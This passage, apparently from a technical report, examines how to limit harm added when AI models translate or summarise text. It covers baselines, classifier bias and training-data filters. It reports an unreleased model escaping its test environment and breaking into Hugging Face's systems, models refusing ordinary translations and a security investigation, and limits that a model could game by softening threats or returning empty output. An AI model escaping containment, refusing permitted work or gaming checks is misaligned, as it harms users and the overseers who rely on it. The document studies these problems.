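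Journalists may encounter refusals on much milder text. *MultiSlav* (2025), a study of translation between Slavic and other languages, tested two older models on standard sentences. GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 109 translations (0.55%) and Google's PaLM-2 for 23 (0.12%). The researchers checked all of these and found subjects such as drugs, explosives, killings and racial stereotypes. The target language also mattered, as one model translated "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" into Polish, but its safety filter blocked the Czech version. These rates are low and the models are out of date, but the sentence could appear in an ordinary news report, and a limit that compared the output with its source would have given no reason to block it.

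A model's refusal can delay security analysts during an emergency. Their work includes rewriting deliberately obscured malicious code in readable form, which is a transformation task. Bianco describes an incident in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's main commercial model refused to help investigate. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, but lost time. Bianco gives no figures for how often such refusals happen and advises security teams to track their own refusal rates.

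Some users can switch tools more easily than others. In this incident, Hugging Face could change models at short notice because running them is its business, but Bianco argues that most organizations couldn't. Attackers can choose a permissive model before they begin. Someone who receives a threat in a language they can't read may know of only one translation tool, and if it refuses to translate the message or softens it, they may not realize they are in danger.

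## Defining the limit: which baseline, and how harm is compared

To apply these limits automatically, developers have to state them exactly. Write x for the source, y for the output and h for the harm score, which runs from 0 to 1. An absolute limit with threshold t is then

h(y) ≤ t

and an input-relative limit with margin e is

h(y) ≤ h(x) + e

Adding a hard ceiling c gives

h(y) ≤ min(c, h(x) + e)

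so the output's score may not exceed c or h(x) + e, whichever is lower.

The table applies all three rules to four invented translations, with t = 0.5, e = 0.1 and c = 0.95.

| Translation | h(x) | h(y) | Absolute limit | Input-relative limit | With hard ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude email, translated well | 0.55 | 0.60 | Withhold | Deliver (up to 0.65) | Deliver (up to 0.65) |
| Job reference, with an insult added by mistake | 0.02 | 0.35 | Deliver | Withhold (up to 0.12) | Withhold (up to 0.12) |
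| Nerve-agent synthesis, translated well | 0.98 | 0.98 | Withhold | Deliver (up to 1.08) | Withhold (up to 0.95) |
| Death threat, softened into a greeting | 0.90 | 0.05 | Deliver | Deliver (up to 1.00) | Deliver (up to 0.95) |

Only the rule with the ceiling handles the first three translations properly. All three rules deliver the softened threat.

The nerve-agent row also shows a problem with bounded scores. The input-relative limit there is 1.08, but no text can score above 1. A margin of 0.1 therefore allows any output when the source scores 0.9 or more. Without the ceiling, a model could add a shortcut to the synthesis and still pass.

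A margin is needed because two good translations of the same text rarely get identical scores, so a margin of zero would block some faithful work. In *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) used the same inequality for image generators, which they said amplify harm when the image's harm exceeds the prompt's by more than a margin, for example when the prompt "black gay man" produces a sexualized picture. They deliberately proposed no value for the margin, arguing that it should depend on the product and that a wider range of people should help decide it.

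### Scores on different scales

The inequality assumes that a score of 0.4 means the same thing for the source and the output. That assumption may fail if one classifier scores Zulu text and another scores English text. Hao and colleagues had a harder version of this problem because one of their classifiers scored text and the other scored images.

One of their solutions was to sort prompts into buckets by text score and look at the distribution of image scores in each bucket, which avoids comparing the two scores directly. An image counted as amplifying harm if it scored above roughly the 95th percentile for its bucket, after the researchers smoothed the thresholds with a straight line. They calculated these thresholds from 497,157 prompts, with four images per prompt generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 without a safety filter.

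This changes the baseline from the prompt to what the generator usually does with similar prompts. Before smoothing, about 5% of the images in each bucket exceed the threshold however well or badly the generator behaves. If a translation model inserted an insult into every sentence, its thresholds would be calculated from those translations, and about 95% of them would pass. Thresholds calculated from good human translations would avoid this.

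A cruder method suits classifiers that return only labels such as "low", "medium" and "high". It counts harm as increased if the output's label is higher than the source's. This requires the two classifiers to use matching scales, and the result depends heavily on where the borders between labels are. If "medium" starts at 0.33 and "high" at 0.66, a rise from 0.32 to 0.34 counts as added harm, but a rise from 0.34 to 0.65 doesn't.

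### Totals, categories and elements

Even with matching scales, a single total can hide added harm. Suppose a landlord writes, "You idiot, the rent is late. I'll come by on Friday." The model's translation reads, "The rent is late. I'll come for you on Friday." The insult score falls from 0.4 to 0 and the threat score rises from 0 to 0.4. The total stays at 0.4, so a limit on the total would allow the translation even though it adds a threat the landlord never made.

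A limit per category catches this. For every category k, it requires

h_k(y) ≤ min(c_k, h_k(x) + e_k)

With a margin of 0.1, the threat score may not exceed 0.1, so the system withholds the translation. Separate margins and ceilings also let a developer allow small increases in rudeness but no increase in weapons instructions.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a more general reason not to subtract improvements from harms. If Alice steals money from Bob and a colleague then gives him the same amount, Bob is no poorer, but the theft still harmed him. The paper's definition of harm therefore counts only losses and treats gains separately. For texts, the equivalent is to sum max(0, h_k(y) − h_k(x)) over all categories. For the landlord's message, this sum is 0.4, while the change in the total is 0.

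Swaps can still happen within a category. If a threat against Ana and Ben in the source becomes a threat against Ana and Carla in the output, the threat score may not change. A limit per element would catch this error by requiring every harmful element of y to match something in x that has the same meaning and is at least as specific. Because it doesn't depend on a score, it also works for sources that already score close to 1. OpenAI's 2025 rule for its models, which allowed only material from the user's input, is close to this limit.

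The elements have to be whole statements, such as a threat, an instruction or a claim about a person. If they were single words, a model could turn "Never mix bleach with ammonia" into "Mix bleach with ammonia", and every word of the output would still come from the source.

More precise limits take more work to check. An absolute limit requires scoring only the output. A limit per category requires scoring the source too, which roughly doubles the work if one classifier returns all the categories. For a limit per element, the checker must split the output into statements, find the harmful ones, locate the matching source passage for each and decide whether the two agree. An output with 40 harmful statements needs 40 such comparisons, and for a translation each one requires a competent bilingual judge, human or model.

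Tracing toxic words in the output back to the source takes less work, but it can't show that the source justified them. Costa-jussà and colleagues traced each toxic word in a translation to the source word that had influenced it most. In 75.6% of the toxic sentences, this was a word describing a person, such as "gangly". Because the method always picks the most influential word, every toxic word had an apparent origin, even though their word lists found nothing toxic in the English source. A trace can still show which word the model mistranslated.

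They also measured how strongly the source as a whole influenced each output word, and treated an influence below 40% as a sign that the model had probably invented the word. Among words traced to a description, 45.6% of the toxic ones were above this threshold, compared with 54.8% of the harmless ones. A filter using only this threshold would have passed nearly half of these toxic words and rejected nearly half of the harmless ones.

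### Four baselines

All of these rules compare the output with the source. Replacing h(x) with a general baseline b gives

h(y) ≤ b + e

and the choice of b can decide the result. Suppose a user pastes in a Hungarian guide to breaking into parked cars and asks for an English translation. The model translates it faithfully. The classifier recognizes such material better in English than in Hungarian, so the output scores 0.60 and the source only 0.50. A free translation tool garbles several steps, and its version scores 0.30. The margin is 0.05.

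| Baseline | b | Highest score allowed | The model's translation (0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source | 0.50 | 0.55 | Withhold |
| A competent faithful rendering | 0.60 | 0.65 | Deliver |
| What the user could get with other tools | 0.30 | 0.35 | Withhold |
| No output at all | 0 | 0.05 | Withhold |

The source is always available as a baseline, but it gives the wrong result here, since the model added nothing and the score rose only because of the classifier.

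Comparing the output with a competent, faithful rendering avoids that error, because both texts are in English. But a system that already had such a rendering wouldn't need the model, so this baseline is more practical for testing a model on texts that people have already translated than for checking live requests.

Good translators also produce different versions, so b may be a range. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes a similar range for people's well-being. If guests at a child's birthday party usually bring gifts worth $15 to $20, a gift in that range neither harms nor benefits the child, while a cheaper one harms the child and a more expensive one benefits the child. If three good translations score between 0.55 and 0.65 for harm, a higher score for another translation suggests added harm, and a much lower one suggests softening.

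If the baseline is a competent rendering of the source, then a competent rendering adds no harm by definition, even when the source is a nerve-agent synthesis. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, raise the same problem about medicine. If the baseline is following the standard guidelines, a doctor who follows them never counts as harming anyone, even a patient who has a rare and severe allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that a baseline action is harmless only compared with itself, and that comparing it with something else can still show harm. For texts, a hard ceiling provides that other comparison.

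If the baseline is no output, b is 0 and the rule becomes h(y) ≤ e, which is an absolute limit with a threshold of e. An absolute limit can therefore be treated as a relative limit whose baseline is always no output.

### Whether doing nothing is harmless

The philosophical literature on harm gives reasons to doubt that silence is a neutral baseline. On the most widely accepted account, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues build on this account but compare the action with a chosen default action instead of with its absence. The default might be a placebo when judging a drug, or standard care when judging a negligent doctor.

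The main example from Richens and colleagues shows how much the default matters. Half of all patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, so 20% die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Richens and colleagues compare both with no treatment. Treatment 1 then harms nobody, because the patients who die would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10%, because half of the patients it kills would have recovered without it.

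Beckers and colleagues get different figures from the same death rates. They compare each treatment with all the alternatives and set the default at being cured, because treatments this effective exist. Treatment 2 then harms the 20% of patients it kills. Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, because Treatment 2 would have cured four-fifths of the 20% who die under Treatment 1. They object to using no treatment as the default because a doctor who treated nobody would then cause no harm.

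The same objection applies to refusals. If the baseline is no output, refusing to translate never counts as harm, even when a moderator misses a threat as a result. Whether a refusal should count depends partly on what the user was entitled to expect. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice doesn't harm Bob by keeping her golf clubs, but a shop clerk does harm him by withholding clubs he has paid for. A hospital that pays for a translation service has a claim much like Bob's against the clerk, while someone trying a free chatbot has a weaker one.

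Both groups say the right default depends on the situation, and neither offers a general method for choosing it. For transformation tasks, the choice should probably depend on the decision being made. Comparing the output with the source suits a live filter, and comparing it with a competent rendering suits a test of the model's accuracy. Comparing it with what other tools produce matters most when a company is deciding whether to offer a capability at all.

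### When another tool would have done it

If the free tool improved and its version of the car guide scored 0.58 instead of 0.30, the model's translation would become acceptable under the other-tools baseline, even though neither the source nor the translation had changed.

A deeper problem is what philosophers call preemption. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob would have lost his clubs either way, so a simple comparison implies that Alice did him no harm. Eve did nothing, so she didn't harm him either. Similarly, if ten tools can translate a dangerous manual equally well, whichever one does it adds nothing compared with the other nine.

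Both research groups reject this conclusion. Richens and colleagues ignore Alice's effect on Eve and compare the theft with a world in which neither of them robs Bob. Beckers and colleagues discuss a man who dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball hits his body. To test whether the heart attack caused his death, they imagine that it didn't happen but hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him. For translation, both methods compare the model's output with a world in which the user gets no translation, because no other tool actually produced one.

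That isn't always the right comparison. Richens and colleagues describe another pair of cases. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob and thereby prevents a second thief from taking $2. In the other, a bystander painlessly kills a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, but most people would say the thief harmed Bob, while some philosophers argue the bystander didn't harm the captive. Richens and colleagues conclude that "harm" can mean either the direct effect of an action or its total effect, including what it prevents others from doing.

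This distinction explains part of the disagreement about the existing-access argument, in which both sides can be right about the same manual. People who point out that many other tools can translate a text are talking about the total effect, which is whether a refusal would make the world any safer. Those who object that a conscientious translator would stop are talking about the direct effect, which is what the translator personally contributes.

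### Sources that change during the task

When the source is still growing as the model works, as in captioning a live meeting, the baseline must specify a time as well as a text. Research on side effects has compared several baselines. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied how to stop a learning agent from causing needless damage, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. They penalized the agent according to how far the world had moved from a baseline, and found that a poorly chosen baseline led it to learn unwanted behavior.

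When the baseline was the world's starting state, the agent interfered with other people. In a simulated sushi restaurant, it took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, which would have changed the world irreversibly. A captioning model has a similar incentive if its baseline is the opening minute of a meeting. If someone makes a threat 20 minutes later, a faithful caption exceeds the limit, and the model can comply only by softening or omitting the threat.

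The researchers also tried comparing the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. In one simulation, they rewarded the agent for saving a vase that would otherwise have fallen off a belt. The agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase broke in the comparison world. A third baseline, which compared each action with doing nothing at that moment, removed this incentive.

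For captions, the equivalent is to compare each line with the words just spoken. This could miss harm that takes several lines to appear. A caption that gives the wrong quantity may seem harmless until a later line names the chemical. Krakovna and colleagues had to allow for similar delays, because a vase placed on a moving belt doesn't break until it reaches the end. Small increases in harm can also accumulate when one output becomes the source for the next.

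### Harm in the text and harm in the world

So far h has measured harm in the text. Harm in the world also depends on who reads the text and what they do with it. A simple estimate of the expected harm is

W = s × n × p

where s is the severity of the damage if a reader acts on the text, n is the number of readers and p is the chance that any one of them acts. The chance depends partly on how easy the text is to use.

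Suppose a pamphlet explains how to disable railway signals, and each attack causes $2 million of damage. The original has 1,000 readers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of acting, so the expected number of attacks is 0.1 and the expected damage is $200,000. A user then asks a model to translate the pamphlet and set it out as numbered steps. The model adds no information, and the harm score stays at 0.6.

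The translation reaches 4,500 new readers, and its clearer layout doubles the chance that each of them will carry out an attack, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. That adds 0.9 expected attacks, which brings the expected total to 1 attack and $2 million of damage, ten times as much as before.

An input-relative limit allows the translation because its harm score is the same as the original's. An absolute limit would allow or block both versions alike. A limit on content can restrict severity, but it doesn't control how many people read the text or how convenient the format is. It also doesn't account for cases where the translation reduces harm in the world, as it might if the only reader is a police officer who could use it to prevent an attack.

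Adding up expected harm ignores how the harm is distributed. Beckers and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to harm one particular person with a policy that gives each of n people a 1 in n chance of the same harm. Both have the same expected harm, but people tend to find it worse to single out one victim. They suggest adding a penalty when a policy harms an identifiable group, which can be a single person, much more than it harms people on average. A translated post that reveals a woman's home address may endanger only her, so the harm could look trivial when summed over all readers and everyone affected. A strict ceiling for private addresses would protect her without any estimate of readership.

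### Why the limit needs a faithfulness requirement

Besides softening the text, a model can pass all of these limits without doing the task by returning an empty output, which has a harm score of 0.

One response is to limit changes in both directions. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish measures that penalize only losses from measures that penalize any change. An input-relative limit is one-sided because only rises count. A two-sided version would require

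|h_k(y) − h_k(x)| ≤ e_k

for every category. The softened threat would fail this test, because its score drops by 0.85. But a translation that moved the threat from Friday to Monday would pass, since the two versions are equally threatening, and the police would come on the wrong day. No comparison of harm scores can detect that mistake.

The limit therefore needs a separate requirement, f(x, y) ≥ q, where f scores the output's faithfulness to the source and q is the lowest acceptable score. The harm limit is still necessary because, although a perfectly faithful output adds no harm, faithfulness scores often average over a whole text, so an output with a harmful addition can pass. If a model translates 299 sentences of a report correctly and inserts an insult into the 300th, 99.7% of the sentences are faithful. The translation would pass a minimum of 95%, but a check for added insults could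 still catch the error.

A developer could combine usefulness and harm in one score instead of setting two requirements. Richens and colleagues subtract a multiple of the harm from the value of the outcome, and Krakovna and colleagues similarly subtract their side-effect penalty from the reward for the task. An empty translation would then score poorly because it is useless, but a sufficiently useful output could compensate for some added harm. That tradeoff makes sense for an agent that must cause some harm to do its task, but a good translation never requires adding a threat that isn't in the source.

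If the source itself exceeds the hard ceiling, a faithful output will too, so the system can't meet both requirements. It should then refuse openly or mark what it has left out, so that the user doesn't mistake a softened version for the original.

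## Measuring the harm a transformation adds

To apply any of these limits, a developer has to measure how much more harmful an output is than its source. Researchers mostly use five instruments, each prone to a different kind of error.

| Instrument | What goes in | What comes out | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | Source and output, with a list for each language | The number of listed terms in each text | Flags harmless uses of a listed word and misses threats in ordinary words |
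| Classifier | Source and output, one at a time | A harm score for each | Scores one language or length more strictly than another |
| Human annotation | Both texts together | Whether there is a critical error, and its type | Annotators disagree about what is critical |
| Groundedness score | Both texts together | A grade from 1 to 5 | Stays high when the output omits something or changes one detail |
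| Language model as judge | Both texts together | Error or no error | Misses subtle changes of meaning |

### Word lists

Word lists cover the most languages. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), Meta's report on a translation model for 200 languages, set the goal of translating toxic language faithfully without adding any. To check for added toxicity, the developers used a list of toxic terms for each language, mostly translated from an English list. The lists contain profanities, common insults, pornographic and hateful terms, bullying words and some names of body parts.

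The program ETOX splits a text into words and checks for matches with a list of toxic terms. It matches only whole words, so "assistant" doesn't count as toxic because of its first three letters. In *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2024) counted a sentence as having added toxicity if the output contained more toxic phrases than the source.

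Matching ignores context. In their 2022 study, Costa-jussà and colleagues had native speakers read every flagged translation in seven languages. All 1,827 flags in Spanish were correct, as were all but one of the 898 in French. But 36% of the 1,192 flags in Western Persian and 29 of the 49 in Simplified Chinese were false, because the listed word had a harmless meaning in that sentence.

The speakers also read up to 300 unflagged translations per language and found missed toxicity in at most 2.9% of them. The researchers had told them to count only other forms of listed words, such as a plural missing from the list, and to ignore anything else they found toxic. The check therefore can't show how much abuse contains no listed word.

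*A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation* (Al Sharou and Specia, 2022) describes a 2017 case in which Facebook translated a Palestinian worker's "good morning" from Arabic into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. A list of insults and profanities would probably have missed this error.

The lists also differ in strictness. Costa-jussà and colleagues found no correlation between a language's rate of added toxicity and the quality of its translations, and they suggested that the rates may partly reflect how sensitive each list is. They left out 36 of the 200 languages, 27 of them because their method couldn't separate the words reliably. They also removed any language with a rate above 5% because they considered its list faulty, so the 5% maximum in their published range is partly due to that cutoff.

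### Critical errors

Human annotators can catch changes of meaning that involve no listed word. For a 2021 competition on detecting translation errors, Specia and colleagues defined five categories of critical error. Al Sharou and Specia added two more. The examples below come from Al Sharou and Specia's paper and from the annotators' guidelines, which Specia published in *Critical error categories and examples*. The translations have been put back into English.

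| Category | Source | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | "You're a band of brothers" | "You're a band of bastards" |
| Health or safety | "Wash your hands, or you will catch the coronavirus" | "Shake hands, or you will catch the coronavirus" |
| Names | "LG releases new smartphone" | "Samsung releases new smartphone" |
| Sentiment or negation | "Don't buy this product!" | "Do buy this product!" |
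| Numbers, times, dates and units | "The meeting is at 8am" | "The meeting is at 8pm" |
| Instructions (added in 2022) | "Can anyone help?" | "Can I help you?" |
| Other critical changes (added in 2022) | "Admin's beware of him" | "Admin is aware of him" |

The taxonomy is input-relative. The guidelines told annotators not to mark toxicity carried over from the source. The same applied to safety, so a faithful translation of the claim that it's safe to wander around Mexico City alone late at night did not count as an error, even though the advice may be dangerous.

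Added toxicity is a much narrower measure. It leaves out deletions, which the taxonomy includes in its toxicity category. A translation that drops an obscenity from an angry message is therefore a critical error but has no added toxicity. The measure also misses dangers added without toxic words, as in the coronavirus example. Deletion can be dangerous too. *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (2024), a study of Arabic posts about mental health, warned that translation errors can hide urgent cases from people screening for depression or suicidal thoughts.

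The taxonomy covers more than added harm because it also counts errors that reduce harm. A wrong quantity in a translated bomb recipe is a critical error whether it makes the bomb work or fail. Anyone using these labels to enforce a harm limit would still have to separate the errors that add harm from those that remove it or make no difference.

Annotators also find the task difficult. In the 2021 competition, three professional translators labeled each of 10,000 translations, and their agreement was low. Al Sharou and Specia repeated the exercise with 100 English sentences, three target languages and three annotators per language. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

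| Target language | Is there a critical error? | Which type is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Italian | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Arabic | 0.71 | 0.42 |

These figures may be too favorable, since the researchers picked the sentences by hand and suspected that two of the Chinese annotators had worked together. Each annotator found, on average, less than one health or safety error, so the results provide little evidence about that category.

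Some annotators marked mere grammar or style errors as critical. Others didn't check a translation against the source when it sounded fluent, so their judgments were absolute rather than input-relative.

### One classifier, two languages

A developer can estimate the harm a transformation adds by scoring the source and the output with a classifier, then subtracting the source's score from the output's. Many researchers have used Perspective API, a Google service whose score estimates how likely people are to find a comment toxic. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) described it as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in several research fields.

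Subtraction works only if the classifier gives equally toxic text the same score in both languages, and Perspective doesn't. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) used it to score German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and their machine translations into English. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. In a sample of 10,000 tweets, the German original typically scored 0.085 higher than its translation.

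Italian tweets hardly changed in score when the researchers translated them into English, which makes it less likely that the translation software had softened the German. When they translated Italian tweets into both German and English, the German versions again scored higher. A few exact scores made up more than 10% of all the German results, which suggests a fault in the classifier.

Suppose a developer uses Perspective to enforce an input-relative limit with a margin of 0.05. If the bias is the same for translations into German, more than half of faithful German translations of such English tweets would exceed the limit. When translating from German into English, the model could add an insult that raises the score by 0.08, and the translation would still typically score lower than the original. Subtracting a fixed correction wouldn't solve the problem, because the gap was larger for more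 toxic tweets. The bias also affects absolute limits. At Perspective's recommended threshold of 0.7, a moderator would remove about ten times as many of the tweets in German as in English.

Portuguese is affected too. *From One to Many* (2024) describes a small test with 50 toxic English sentences and their Portuguese translations, which the researchers had checked by hand. The Portuguese version scored higher in 34 of the 50 pairs.

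One remedy is to translate the output back and score both texts in the same language. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a study of how safety training affects models in different languages, used back-translation to check its results. The overall results changed little on average, and never by more than 0.07, but the two sets of individual judgments correlated at only about 0.8. Back-translation may therefore be good enough for comparing models but less reliable for deciding whether to withhold a particular output.

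Translating text into English before classifying it also introduces a second translator, which may soften the text or refuse to translate it. *Translate, then Detect* found that translating first helped more when the translation was better. Where a classifier trained on similar data already existed, translating first did better in only three of seven languages.

Test sets rarely measure added harm directly. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) sorts toxicity datasets into three groups: toxic texts with polite rewrites, single texts with labels, and prompts for a model to continue. None of these tasks requires the output to preserve the source's harm. A metric in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) comes closer by comparing the source, the output and a reference version. In that study, its agreement with human ratings was weaker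 in German and Hindi.

According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on December 31, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the measurements made with it or score new systems on the same scale.

### Summaries and speech

Length causes a similar problem within a single language. Suppose a 1,000-word complaint contains ten insults, and a faithful 100-word summary quotes four of them. The number of insults falls from ten to four, but their share of the words rises from 1% to 4%. Limiting the summary to the source's density of insults would block it despite its being faithful, while limiting it to the source's count would let the model invent six more.

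Classifiers seem to respond to the density of harmful content. When Chu and colleagues mixed harmful passages with longer harmless text, the detection rates of four safety filters fell by at least 0.25. The researchers found automatic labels so unreliable in these tests that they labeled the responses by hand. A long, mostly harmless source can therefore score too low, which makes a faithful summary look more harmful than the original. A developer could reduce this problem by scoring the source in passages about as long as the summary and using the highest score as the baseline.

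Nogara and colleagues cite earlier work in which Perspective gave sentences noticeably different scores when they were changed from active to passive voice, even though their meaning stayed the same. A harmless paraphrase could therefore exceed a narrow margin because of its wording alone.

In their 2024 study, Costa-jussà and colleagues transcribed speech with Whisper, a speech recognition model, and then ran ETOX on the transcript. If the translation is also spoken, a toxic word in its transcript could come from the translation, the synthetic voice or the transcription. Transcription can also hide toxicity. In one Catalan transcript, the word list missed "imbè", apparently the start of "imbècil". Transcripts omit tone of voice, so this method can't detect when the synthetic voice makes a neutral sentence sound threatening.

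### Groundedness scores

A groundedness score measures how much of an output comes from the source, not how harmful the output is. Chu and colleagues used Mistral 7B, a small language model, to grade responses for groundedness with a prompt written by Microsoft. In one test, they gave models two versions of the same writing task, one limited to the supplied passage and one that also allowed the models to use their own knowledge. Responses to the limited version scored significantly higher, as they should if the measure works.

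A low groundedness score on a harmful output is the most useful result for detecting added harm, since the model probably supplied some of the harm. A high score is less informative, partly because omissions don't lower it. Summaries had the highest average score of the nine tasks, although they leave out most of their source, and a translation that omits a threat could also score 5.

Averages across models can mislead too. The average of 4.65 for advice on spreading the harmful content gives all nine models equal weight, although Llama 3's average of 2.2 comes from only about five flagged responses. The other eight models averaged 4.95, so the overall figure understates how closely the advice was tied to the passages.

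### Language models as judges

A language model can also read both texts and judge whether the meaning has changed. In *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) gave models an English sentence and its German translation and asked whether the translation contained a major error. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers, and remains meaningful when errors are rare.

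The table compares six models that received only an instruction against two kinds of trained model. One is the best of five encoders, an older type of model that classifies text but doesn't write it. The other is GPT-4o mini after further training on about 170,000 labeled translations.

| Test set | Six models with only an instruction | Best encoder | GPT-4o mini after training |
|---|---|---|---|
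| WMT-21 (the 2021 competition) | 0.16 to 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| WMT-22 (the 2022 competition) | 0.11 to 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| SynCED-EnDe 2025 | 0.53 to 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The same judges score almost perfectly on one test set and poorly on another. *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025) built the easier set by translating English sentences with DeepL and having GPT-4o insert one error into each translation that was meant to be wrong. Because language models rarely make openly toxic errors, it deliberately added slurs, offensive adjectives or unsafe commands to create them. A slur in an otherwise correct sentence is easy to spot, so high scores on this set don't show that a judge can catch real mistakes.

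Inconsistent labels may partly explain the low scores on the 2021 set. Professional translators often disagreed about these translations, and no judge can closely match inconsistent labels. Chopra and colleagues tested only one language pair. Their models are also older than the leading ones of late 2026, so newer judges may do better.

Judges have also struggled in languages with little training data. In *Translate, then Detect*, translating single texts into English and using a traditional classifier identified toxicity more accurately than a small language model did in six of seven such languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a report on multilingual safety tests, found language models promising as a first check but concluded that people were still necessary for subtle or mixed cases. When the model and human judgments differed, the researchers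 used the human one.

These judges looked for any major error or for toxicity in a single text, not for added harm. A developer could instead ask a judge to list every harmful statement in the output that has no counterpart in the source. This would enforce the limit statement by statement and give a human reviewer a specific list to check.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a developer runs a detector on 10,000 outputs, 1% of which contain added harm. The detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

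- Of the 100 outputs with added harm, it flags 80 and misses 20.
- Of the 9,900 without added harm, it flags about 50.

The detector flags about 130 outputs, and 62% of the flags are correct. If only 0.1% of the outputs contain added harm, the same detector produces 8 correct flags and about 50 false ones, so 14% are correct.

Costa-jussà and colleagues took their main test sentences from an existing dataset that inserts nearly 600 descriptions of people into templates. These sentences generally triggered more added toxicity than a set of ordinary formal sentences. The word lists used to detect toxicity had high rates of false flags on the formal sentences, where native speakers confirmed only four toxic terms in Kinyarwanda, one in Simplified Chinese and none in the other languages they checked.

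False flags also inflate the measured rate of added harm. In the second case, the detector flags 0.58% of outputs, nearly six times the true rate. A developer who knows how often the detector errs can correct for this:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For the first case, this gives (1.3% − 0.5%) ÷ (80% − 0.5%), or about 1%. When harm is rare, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can greatly change the corrected estimate. If the developer in the second case assumed a false alarm rate of 0.6% instead of 0.5%, the estimate would be below zero.

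A false alarm rate of 0.5% is also optimistic for general harm classifiers. Chu and colleagues compared several of them with human labels. Meta's Llama Guard 2 and 3 and the OpenAI classifier used in the study were right about 80% of the time, and Perspective and the first Llama Guard less than 73%. The two human annotators agreed closely, with a score of 0.89 where 1 is perfect, so most of the errors probably came from the classifiers.

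Those results are for single texts, but an input-relative limit requires judging both the source and the output. If a classifier is right 80% of the time on both harmful and harmless texts, and its errors on the source and the output are independent, it will wrongly flag added harm in 16% of faithful translations of harmless texts. This happens when it correctly passes the source (80%) but wrongly flags the output (20%).

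If all 10,000 sources were harmless, that would mean about 1,580 false flags and only 64 correct ones. The real number of false flags would probably be lower, because the classifier will often misclassify the same phrase in both the source and the translation, and the two errors then cancel out. To find out how much lower, a developer would need to have people check a sample of source and output pairs, including some that the classifier didn't flag.

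## Enforcing the limit in training and at output

A developer who can measure added harm, even roughly, can use that measurement to choose training data, reward the model during training, guide its output as it generates text, and filter the result. Most experiments so far have used dedicated translation models from 2022 and 2023. Researchers either cleaned the training data or intervened as the model generated text.

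### Training pairs with toxicity on one side

Translation models learn from pairs of sentences that should mean the same thing, but software does much of the pairing and makes mistakes. If it pairs the subtitle "Let's go" with the Spanish for "Shut up, idiot", that pair teaches the model to add insults. Meta's *No Language Left Behind* examined a sample of training pairs that seemed to contain toxic words and found that many were mismatched. In most of the mismatched pairs, one sentence had nothing that corresponded to the toxic words in the other, and in some it had a much milder version.

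To fix this, they counted the listed toxic words on each side of a pair and dropped the pair if the counts differed by too much. They kept pairs that were toxic on both sides, because a model can't learn to translate insults if its training data contains none. This amounts to an input-relative limit on training data. They made an exception for pairs they had created by machine-translating web text, where they didn't restrict the filter to added toxicity because so much of the text was pornographic or abusive.

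Costa-jussà and colleagues (2022) tested how strict such a filter should be. They trained small models to translate English into eight languages, using four versions of the training data, and counted the toxic words detected in the translations.

| Training pairs removed | Basque | Spanish | French | All eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,167 | 2,320 | 7,168 | 17,080 |
| Counts differ by more than one | 1,373 | 1,171 | 6,071 | 14,007 |
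| Counts differ at all | 129 | 247 | 966 | 1,853 |
| Any toxic word on either side | 14 | 0 | 1,182 | 1,304 |

Allowing a difference of one toxic word between the two sides of a pair achieved little, and detections rose in three of the eight languages. This is probably because many bad pairs have a single toxic word on one side. Dropping every unbalanced pair cut detections by 89%, nearly as much as the 92% from dropping every pair with a toxic word. The filter removed unbalanced pairs regardless of which side had more toxic words, so it also removed pairs that would have taught the models to soften toxic language.

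Filtering barely changed translation quality in languages other than French. In those languages, the filtered models scored within one point of the unfiltered model on chrF, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. The unfiltered French model scored about 17 points below the filtered ones, so something else may have gone wrong in its training. The quality test also used ordinary sentences with almost no toxic content, so it couldn't show whether models trained without any toxic pairs could still translate an insult.

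The filter depends on the quality of its word lists. *MADLAD-400* (2023), a paper on a large multilingual dataset, tried the filter and found it unusable in most cases. It removed a lot of pornography in Chinese and Korean, but in most other languages it removed sentences containing harmless words that matched toxic ones. Some lists included words such as "mercy" and "purity", which are common in translations of the Quran. *Seamless* (2023), Meta's report on speech translation, applied the filter to speech by counting toxic words in transcripts. It allowed the counts to differ by one, the setting that had achieved little in the 2022 experiment.

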